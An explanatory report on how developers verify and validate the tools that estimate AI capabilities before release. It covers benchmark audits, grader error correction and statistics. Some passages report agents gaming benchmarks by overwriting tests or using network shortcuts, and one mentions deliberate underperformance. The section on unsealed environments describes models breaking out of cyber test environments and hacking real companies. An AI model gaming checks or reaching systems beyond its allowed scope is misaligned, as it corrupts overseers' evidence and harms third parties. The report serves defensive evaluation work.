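# Verifying and documenting the tools that estimate AI capabilities before release

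## What the tools are and how release decisions use them

AI developers use capability-estimation tools to estimate, before releasing a model, what it can do and what harm it could help someone do. Such a tool includes the tasks, the environment in which the model works on them, the settings, the grader that scores the answers, the statistics, and the report given to whoever decides on the release. Developers need these tools because they train a language model on a large body of text instead of programming its abilities one by one, so they find out what it can do mostly by trying it.

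Developers use the result to decide whether to deploy the model publicly, keep it inside the company, restrict it, add safeguards or withhold it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before the developer decides. When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's tests and the reasons for release. The tools themselves need checking because a faulty estimate looks much like a sound one in a system card.

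### One estimate from start to finish

An estimate starts from a written description of a hazard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, places the company's model Astra at the level OpenAI calls Critical for cybersecurity. By this OpenAI means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human direction. No developer can check that description directly, because doing so would mean carrying out a series of break-ins, so developers have to use a harmless test instead.

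Choosing the stand-in requires what evaluators call risk modelling. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes this as mapping the path from a measurable ability, such as a certain coding skill, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer chooses fifty capture-the-flag challenges. Each is a small computer system with a secret string of characters, the flag, hidden inside it, and the model can reach the flag only by exploiting a weakness in the system.

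A language model on its own only produces text, so the developer runs it in a harness. This software passes the model's commands to the target system, returns the output, handles errors, and stops the attempt when the budget runs out. The same model may score quite differently under two harnesses. The developer also has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using prompts, extra tools, computing budget or further training to bring out what the model can do.

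The grader in this example is a simple program that compares the submitted string with the flag. Open-ended answers need a more complex grader. For questions about how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure, the AI Security Institute has a second language model mark the answers against a rubric written by domain experts, and the institute calibrates these marks against those of human experts.

Suppose the model captures 8 flags out of 50, or 16%. If the 50 challenges are a fair sample of many similar ones, the standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84 / 50), about 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 26%. The developer decided beforehand that a score of 50% would count as reaching the hazardous level. The whole interval is below 50%, so the report concludes that the model has not reached that level. Some evaluators convert such scores into a time horizon, the length of task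 at which they expect the model to succeed half the time.

That example depended heavily on the 50% figure. The challenges don't show how capturing half the flags relates to attacks on real companies, so that link has to come from the risk model. The AI Security Institute says it is still working towards defining in advance which results count as above each threshold.

### The kinds of tool

Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program or a language model can score. They are cheap enough to cover many subjects quickly. NIST, the American standards agency, recommends them particularly when time, expertise or resources are short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. This advice appears in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guideline of January 2026. The AI Security Institute advises against drawing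 strong claims from automated tests alone.

In agent tasks, the model works through many steps with tools, as in the capture-the-flag example. These tasks show whether a model can plan, recover from its mistakes and finish a job. Evaluators have not settled whether to build more tasks that are narrow and easy to score or more that are larger, open-ended and closer to real work.

A human uplift study compares how well people perform with the AI model's help and how well others perform with only existing tools such as internet search. The difference is the uplift. For hazards that involve a human wrongdoer, this method comes closest to measuring how much the model would help that person. But it is slow and needs careful design, and the organisers have to find tasks that don't teach anyone anything dangerous.

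In expert red-teaming, specialists test the model over an extended time. They may probe the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. The specialists notice things that no fixed question would have caught. However, they usually try each scenario only once, so they can't tell how much the result would vary on a second attempt.

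The estimates that take the least work involve no hazardous subject matter. Scaling laws link the computing power used to train a model with its general capability. The AI Security Institute has used them as a rough guide to which systems deserve testing, while acknowledging that this could miss dangerous ones. A combined index places models on one scale by fitting an ability value to each model and a difficulty value to each of many benchmarks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to set industry-wide limits on capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub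 Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. None of these general measures shows whether a model can do the particular thing that worries people.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who use computer simulations to decide whether a spacecraft or a heart valve will hold have long had to say when a simulation can be trusted, and their vocabulary carries over well to tools that estimate AI capabilities. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which goes back to the agency's response to the loss of the shuttle Columbia, defines verification as determining how far a simulation complies with its requirements and specifications. It defines validation as determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". In *Assessing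 the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Pathmanathan (2024) describes verification more simply as checking whether the engineers implemented the simulation correctly, and validation as checking whether it represents the real world accurately.

Intended uses matter because evaluators can validate a tool only for a specific claim. The same fifty challenges might work well for comparing two versions of a model but be useless for deciding whether either is dangerous.

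The invented developer's engineers verify the tool, and it passes. A known solution to every challenge scores 50 out of 50, and a script that does nothing scores 0. The grader accepts each correct flag and rejects nearly correct ones. Every target system is reset before each attempt, and a colleague who repeats the whole run from the written specification gets a similar score.

Then security experts run the same model against twelve replicas of defended company networks, and it breaks into seven. All fifty challenges turn out to concern websites, where this model is weak, but it is very good at finding memory errors in compiled programs. The tool met its specification, but the specification left out most of the hazard. The tool therefore passes verification but fails validation for the claim the developer based on it. The numbers are made up, but the AI Security Institute has found that performance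 can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, and it warns that a low score in one is not enough to judge the others.

Exposing this took outside data, which the simulation literature calls a comparator; further debugging would not have been enough. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021) insist in *In silico trials* that there is no validation without comparator data. They also rightly put verification first, because a comparison with reality is hard to interpret while the tool still has bugs of unknown size.

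AI evaluation is weakest in its comparators. Engineers have a milder form of this problem. Viceconti and colleagues describe a simulation of how bone changes around a hip implant, which engineers may validate on synthetic bone in a test rig even though they mean to use it for living patients. AI evaluators have no acceptable equivalent of that rig for a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. The AI Security Institute uses proxies that domain experts help to justify, and it intends automated scores to correlate with the results of red-teaming and uplift studies. This approach is sensible, but those studies are also proxies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the test settings.

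### How much checking a tool needs

Fully validating every tool would take longer than any release schedule allows. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) faced the same difficulty with medical devices and addressed it in a 2018 standard, V&V 40. According to early committee slides, *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, the standard was meant to settle how much verification and validation a given use requires, since other standards already covered how to do it.

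The engineers first state a question of interest, which has to be specific and about the world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Pathmanathan's example is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading that its makers expect. The engineers then define the context of use, which states what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. From these they assess "model risk", the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequence of deciding wrongly. "Model" here means the simulation, which corresponds to the capability-estimation tool, not the AI model. Before collecting the evidence, the engineers set credibility goals in proportion to the model risk.

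NASA uses the same two dimensions to decide how fully its standard should apply:

| Influence of the results | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Low need | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Low need | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Low need | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
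| Minor | Low need | Low need | Low need | Discretion | Discretion |
| Negligible | Low need | Low need | Low need | Low need | Discretion |

"Full" marks clear candidates for every requirement in the standard, and "discretion" leaves the decision to programme managers and NASA's technical authority. The fifty challenges would fall in the catastrophic category, because an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people, and NASA counts a death or a permanent disability as catastrophic. If the score is the only evidence, its influence is controlling. The developer can lower that influence by adding other credible tests and the record of similar earlier models in use, but only to moderate, because NASA's definitions of the lower levels require observations of the real system in its real environment. Before release there are none, or at best a few from use inside the company. On a strict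 reading of the matrix, then, practically every pre-release tool that bears on a deadly hazard would need full rigour.

NASA allows programmes to adjust the matrix, and applying it to AI is an analogy. The FDA's guidance on simulation excludes purely statistical and data-driven models, though the FDA (2025) has since proposed, in a draft, a similar risk-based framework for AI models that produce evidence about drugs. The practical advice still applies. For instance, V&V 40 grades evidence from bench tests by whether they used a single sample, several samples but too few, or a statistically relevant number. A red-team scenario that experts try once would get the lowest grade. If a team cannot carry out the checks that a use requires, the ASME committee suggests redefining the use. For an AI developer, this would mean giving the tool less weight in the decision.

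### Ruling in, ruling out, and the two errors

Evaluators rule a capability in when they conclude from the evidence that a model has it, and rule it out when they conclude that the model lacks it. The two conclusions need very different evidence. If a model breaks into a well-defended replica once and the evaluators can confirm how it did so, that is nearly enough to rule the capability in, even if the model fails ten later attempts. Ruling a capability out means claiming that the model would also fail under conditions the evaluators did not try, such as other tasks, better prompts, more computing power, and more patient users. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it is far from being able to claim that it elicits anything near the maximum capability a well-motivated actor might reach.

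If a model fails all of fifty independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. An attacker who made a hundred attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. Yet a release decision often depends on ruling out a dangerous capability. Developers can support such a decision with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists inability arguments, which hold that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, among the usual foundations of a safety case.

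A tool that underestimates a hazard can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Weak elicitation and narrow tasks, like the fifty website challenges, cause underestimates, and a model might also perform below its ability on purpose. Overestimates can come from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which can make recall look like skill. Evaluators can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the test tasks, so the AI Security Institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing. An overestimate delays or restricts a useful model, and in cybersecurity it may keep the model from defenders who need the same skills as attackers. For the gravest hazards an underestimate is the worse mistake, but a tool that rated every model as dangerous would not help anyone decide what to release.

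### How frameworks tie results to safeguards

A developer's safety framework, its policy on severe risks, sets out what should follow from a result. Stelling and colleagues found twelve companies that had published one. The basic rule is that if a measured indicator of risk reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that cannot meet this rule should commit to pausing development or deployment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks before a High model is deployed. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to deploy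 it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, and these differ by subject. As AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets the policy, High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls and, for external deployment, protection against misuse, whereas High capability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

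Most frameworks are much less exact than the conditional form suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They measured written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score. They also found that thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining a measurable condition. A developer whose model scores 16%, with an interval from 6% to 26%, may therefore have no number to compare that result with, and someone in the company has to judge whether it amounts to "severe".

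## Verification: checking tasks, graders and test environments

The developer has to be sure that a score of 16% is valid before anyone can judge whether it amounts to a severe risk. A wrong answer key, a faulty grader or a network connection left open by mistake can badly distort a score.

Evaluators have fairly detailed advice on how to look for such faults. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests of language models. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft guideline and, for tests of agents, refers evaluators to other works, including *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

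Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent test. Task validity requires that a model can complete a task if and only if it has the capability the evaluators want to measure. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the model has completed the task. Despite the word "validity", most of the checks they derive are what engineers call verification, because they test whether the tool works as designed.

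### Known-answer checks

Verification starts with experts reading the tasks. The International Network recommends that evaluators inspect test items by hand where they can, and Zhu and colleagues want them to confirm that each task's answer key and set-up are correct. For instance, a biologist might notice that a question has three defensible answers but the key allows only one.

Evaluators can then run the tool on inputs whose correct score they already know. One such input is a reference solution, a script that completes each task in a known way. It should pass every time. If it fails, either the task is impossible or the environment or the grader is broken. A task that works at first can also break later. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates an ordinary desktop computer, many browser tasks rely on graders that look for particular elements on live websites. The websites changed,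 and when Zhu and colleagues examined the 46 tasks in the browser section, 13 no longer worked. As a result, the leading open-source agent's score on that section was 28 percentage points too low. A reference solution that passed when the benchmark was new would have failed on those tasks later, so evaluators need to rerun it before each use or, as Zhu and colleagues advise, freeze the whole environment.

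An agent that does nothing should fail every task. But on τ-bench, where agents handle customer service for an airline and a retailer, an agent that returns empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. This happens because some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts an unchanged booking database as success. On these tasks, the grader passes an agent that never read the request as well as one that recognised it as impossible and refused it properly. Evaluators shouldn't simply subtract 38 points from every other score, though, because a capable agent may have refused properly.

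Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in this way. Seven broke the condition on tasks, seven broke the condition on graders, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. They also helped to repair an eleventh, CVE-Bench, during its development. The errors they measured were often large:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Fault | Effect on the score |
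|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Paid software work | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench | Customer service | Doing nothing, or printing the whole database, can count as success | Up to 40 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit known weaknesses in web software | The grader accepts signs of an attack that did not work, and the network offers a shortcut | 33 points too high |
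| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Operate websites | Loose text matching, and a language-model grader that nobody had validated | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | Websites changed after the release | 28 points too low in the browser section |

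KernelBench's tests pass code that works only for one input shape. Submitting a reference solution and an empty file would not have exposed this fault, because the tests correctly pass the first and fail the second. Evaluators therefore also need to submit answers that are deliberately almost right. SWE-Lancer's tests were in a password-protected archive whose contents an agent could replace without the password. Finding that flaw required a tester who tried to get full marks without doing the work. Evaluators can fix such flaws before anyone knows how often models exploit them.

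### Three benchmark audits

SWE-bench Verified turned out to be badly flawed even though its design includes both known-answer checks. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real fault in open-source Python software. The model receives the fault report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Some of these tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix, so an agent that does nothing fails and the reference solution passes. OpenAI also paid for expert review when it selected the 500 tasks from 1,699 in 2024, and three software engineers examined each one independently.

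OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second, more thorough review, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

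In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required some detail that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description had left out. In one of these cases, the developers' original change had fixed three problems, but the task described only one. The reference solutions passed all these tests because the developers had written the tests to go with them. Evaluators could have found many of the flawed tests by using a second correct solution, written by someone who had not seen the first.

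By February 2026, developers had relied on the benchmark for eighteen months and routinely reported their scores on it when they released models. OpenAI says that tracking this kind of capability is an important part of its Preparedness Framework. The strict tests lowered scores. A model that failed all 82 tasks could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests may have accounted for most of the apparent room for improvement.

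Contamination pushed scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes that described the hidden requirement. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to fifteen turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description. Earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix, which also raised scores. The upward and downward errors partly cancel out, but how much depends on what each model saw in training.

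OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Auditing failures can reveal tests that reject right answers, but it misses most tests that accept wrong ones, because those turn up mostly among the successes, which OpenAI did not audit. Starting from failures makes sense for a hazard test, where an underestimate is usually the worse mistake. But a developer who examines only the failures will tend to revise its scores upwards.

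OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the tasks' code investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were found to be broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation, about five months after making it. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months.

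Overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions mostly lower scores here, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. Tests that cover too little raise scores, because incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. By the engineers' count, a model that passed every sound task and every task whose tests cover too little would score about 75%, below the 80.3% that models had achieved. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or faulty instructions, either by guessing the hidden requirement or by remembering it. OpenAI did find some contamination, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified. Because models can pass some broken tasks, evaluators can't correct an old score by simply dividing it by 0.7.

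Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar share of faults in its own benchmark FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians and checked by others. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the 12 June entry in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI had completed the main collection of 300 problems in February 2025 and the 50 hardest in June 2025, so people had used them for about fifteen months and nearly a year respectively before the notice.

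Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, so the errors had pushed estimates down. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 hardest problems. If each fault made the right answer count as wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on those 50. A developer could still have used the old scores with some confidence to compare two models, but anyone checking whether a model was below a fixed level would have had the wrong figure.

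OpenAI points out that models can now inspect prompts, tests and attempts for such faults in a depth that was previously too expensive. Human reviewers are still useful, as they judged more of the flagged SWE-bench Pro tasks broken than the agents did. To avoid contamination, evaluators need tasks that developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a July 2026 program in which NIST tests models on data it keeps from developers, beginning with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety.

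### Measuring and correcting grader error

Like overly strict tests, language models that mark open-ended answers sometimes reject right answers, and they also accept wrong ones. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to compare the grading model's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. If evaluators know how often the model makes each kind of mistake, they can work out the effect on the score.

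Let *r* be the share of right answers that the grader rejects and *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured success rate is then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − *r*) + (1 − true rate) × *w*

Suppose the grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the model answers half the questions correctly. The measured rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425, or 42.5%. The same grader distorts other scores by different amounts:

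| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 100% | 80% |

This grader makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. It therefore understates the progress from one model to the next, and a perfect model would score only 80%. If a developer has set its hazard level at 50%, as in the earlier example of the fifty challenges, a model would not reach a measured 50% until its true rate was 60%.

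Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − *w*) / (1 − *r* − *w*)

In the example, this is (0.425 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.5. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Evaluators need to know both how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. A single rate of agreement with experts isn't enough. If a model answers only 5% of questions correctly, a useless grader that rejects every answer will still agree with the experts 95% of the time. Experts therefore need to mark enough right answers and enough wrong ones to estimate both error rates. Right answers may be scarce for a hazardous capability that models rarely show. Experts can write some themselves, though a grader may treat a human's answers differently from a model's.

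The error rates also have to apply to the model under test. Rates measured on an older model's answers may not carry over to a new model that writes longer or more persuasive ones, and graders tend to make more mistakes on harder questions. If the grader rejects 20% of right answers from one model and 10% from another, the second will look better even when the two are equally good. A corrected rate below zero or above 100% suggests that the error rates are wrong or the samples were too small.

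The correction also widens the confidence interval. Suppose the 42.5% comes from 400 independent answers. Without correction, the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 47%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model is below the 50% level. If the evaluators estimated the error rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected estimate is 50%, with an interval from about 41% to 59%. This interval is nearly twice as wide, but it includes the true value.

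The International Network also mentions prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine-marked answers with a smaller number marked by humans. In its simplest form, experts re-mark a random sample of the model's answers. If the experts accept 50% of the sample and the machine accepted 42.5%, the evaluators add the 7.5-point difference to the machine-marked score for the full set. They don't need to know the two error rates separately, but they need a new expert-marked sample for each model.

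These checks assume that the experts' marks are correct. Experts can disagree, so a second expert should mark at least some of the sample when the questions are open-ended. If two experts agree on only 85% of the answers, comparing a grader with either of them can't show that it is 95% accurate. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem when a program can check the answer, as in capture-the-flag tasks, provided that they have tested the program.

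### Trial runs, transcripts and the served model

A tool with sound tasks and a sound grader can still go wrong when it is run. The International Network advises evaluators to begin with small runs on part of the data, to confirm that the logs are complete and the scores plausible, and to alternate these with larger runs until they are confident in the set-up. Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking trial runs for easy tasks that every agent fails, which may be impossible, and hard tasks that agents pass, which may have a shortcut. They found one of the faults in CVE-Bench this way. Agents consistently passed the tests for one kind of attack, in which they had to make a web application contact a certain server, but they could also contact the server themselves. Once Zhu and colleagues closed this route, the agents' success rates fell by 10%.

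Evaluators also need to read transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did and what the environment returned. A score of zero looks the same whether the model lacked the skill, refused the request, misread the instructions or lost its connection. Suppose the developer in the earlier example reads the 42 failed attempts at capturing a flag and finds that the target system had crashed in ten of them. The model then captured 8 of the 40 flags it could have reached, or 20% rather than 16%. The International Network suggests starting with failed runs and strange results, and sorting the causes into categories to track them across runs. Evaluators should also read some successful runs to find leaked answers and shortcuts.

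A large test produces too many transcripts for people to read them all, so evaluators can search for telltale phrases, such as those used in refusals, or have a language model scan the transcripts for particular behaviour. That model is also a grader, and the International Network recommends checking it against human labels in the same way as other graders.

The copy of the model that the evaluators test can also be faulty. The company that runs the model may have quantised it, which means storing its internal numbers less precisely to save memory. The software that runs it may have a bug, or may format messages differently from those used in training. The model still answers fluently, but less well. The International Network advises evaluators to try a few questions first and compare the results with scores published by the developer or others.

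This advice is hard to follow before a release, when no one has published any scores. An outside evaluator can ask the developer for its results on a set of harmless questions, then run the same questions on its own copy of the model and compare. The set has to be large enough to show that a model has become somewhat weaker. The International Network suggests two to five items for early exploration, which is only enough to notice that a model produces nonsense. If a fault lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 60%, the model will still answer at least four of five questions correctly about a third of the time.

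Finally, evaluators have to know which version of the tool produced a score. FrontierMath scores from before and after June 2026, for example, come from different sets of problems, so a rise between them may have nothing to do with the models. The International Network recommends numbering versions so that readers can tell a design change from a bug fix, and recording the commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of the software. If evaluators fix the commit before the main run, they can't change the grader halfway through without leaving a trace. A fixed commit also makes it easier to recompute old results after someone finds an error, as METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had to do because of a mistake in its statistical model.

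### Test environments that were not sealed

Evaluators need to verify the test environment, meaning the computers and network connections that the model can use, as carefully as the grader. In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that they had not done this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that the company's models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations while trying to capture flags in fictional ones. The environments belonged to Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers.

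Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Both companies had assumed that the environment was isolated, and neither noticed that it wasn't. They had also assumed that an invented company existed only in the exercise, but its name matched a real website. Because the prompt described everything as simulated and set no limits on where to look for the flag, the model mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

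Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. This is another known-answer test, in which a script inside the environment tries to connect to outside addresses before the model starts, and every attempt must fail. Looking up each invented company name in the public register of domains would take a few minutes. Anthropic also thinks the model probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

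The earliest incidents date from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months when Anthropic began looking on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and reached the company Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. In some of the runs, the model had written in its reasoning that the system it had reached was real, so a person who read those transcripts could have noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything themselves.

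Reading a random sample of transcripts would probably have missed the incidents, however, because they involved only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read a thousand transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six. For faults this rare, evaluators need automated searches of all the logs, or alarms that go off during the test. One connection test at the start would have taken far less work than either.

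An open environment also makes the score unreliable. A model with internet access may find published solutions to the challenges, which would inflate its score. But in two of the three incidents, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target it was supposed to attack. If the target was unavailable, a failed run did not show that the model lacked skill. Running a reference solution in the same environment shortly before the test would have shown whether the target was reachable.

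Other developers had relied on the same supplier, Irregular. OpenAI reported that a misconfigured Irregular environment, meant to be isolated, had let its models onto the public internet. On 5 August Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had reached another company's systems, and Irregular told CNN that the cause was the same fault in the environment (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta learned of the breach from Irregular (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*).

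A similar case involving Google became public in September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Irregular again attributed this to an invented company name that matched a real internet domain, and to some environments having internet access by mistake. Google said that the incidents did not damage the companies and that it has since adjusted its testing procedures with the supplier.

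Developers often hire outside evaluators to get a second opinion that doesn't depend on their own tools. In this case one supplier's mistake affected four developers, so agreement between their results would have been weaker evidence than it seemed. A developer who uses an outside environment has to test it from the inside, or at least obtain the results of someone else's test, rather than rely on a statement that the environment is isolated.

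Isolation will also become harder to check. A person familiar with the Meta case told Gold that some environments deliberately allow limited internet access to imitate real threats, and that more complex evaluations leave more room for mistakes. For such an environment, evaluators need to write down which connections they mean to allow, then confirm that those work and that the others they try fail. Irregular says it has fixed the known faults and is preparing a paper on running such tests securely. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objects that the company's account of its remedies lacks dates, named owners and criteria outsiders could use to verify the improvements.

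## Checking the statistics that turn scores into estimates

Evaluators with sound tasks, a working grader and a sealed environment still have to turn the scores into an estimate. A mistake in that calculation doesn't show up in the transcripts, so they have to check for it separately.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

The developer in the earlier example reported that the model captured 16% of the flags, with an interval from 6% to 26%. Whether that interval is right depends on what the developer wants to know. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all questions similar enough to have been included.

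Suppose the developer runs each of the fifty challenges ten times. The model captures the flag every time in six of them, half the time in four, and never in the other forty. The average is still 16%. If the developer only wants to know about these fifty challenges, the only random variation comes from the four with inconsistent results. The standard error is √(4 × 0.25 / 10) / 50, or about 0.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 15% to 17%.

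For generalised accuracy, the developer also has to account for the fact that a different fifty challenges could have given a different result. The success rates of the individual challenges have a standard deviation of about 0.34. Dividing this by √50 gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points and an interval from about 7% to 25%. Running each challenge a thousand times would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only fifty challenges.

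A release decision usually needs generalised accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the developer's fifty challenges. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower purposes, such as checking whether an update has made a model worse at a fixed set of tasks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. If evaluators report one score without saying which accuracy it measures, readers can't tell whether a new model is better in general or only better on these questions.

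"Similar" also limits the claim. Because the fifty challenges all concerned websites, even a perfectly calculated interval covers only website challenges.

Evaluators usually estimate either quantity with a plain average. Keller and colleagues compare this with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. It gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. In its simplest form, with *p* as the probability of a right answer:

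log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method is "linear" because it adds and subtracts abilities and difficulties, and "generalised" because it converts the result into a probability. "Mixed" means it treats the abilities as fixed numbers but the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. Evaluators estimate how much difficulty varies across that population, then average the AI model's chance of success over it to get the model's generalised accuracy.

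Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and the plain average gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals. A narrow interval is only useful if it is correct, which nobody can confirm on real benchmarks because the true accuracy is unknown. Keller and colleagues therefore also used simulated data, where they could check their estimates against the true accuracy.

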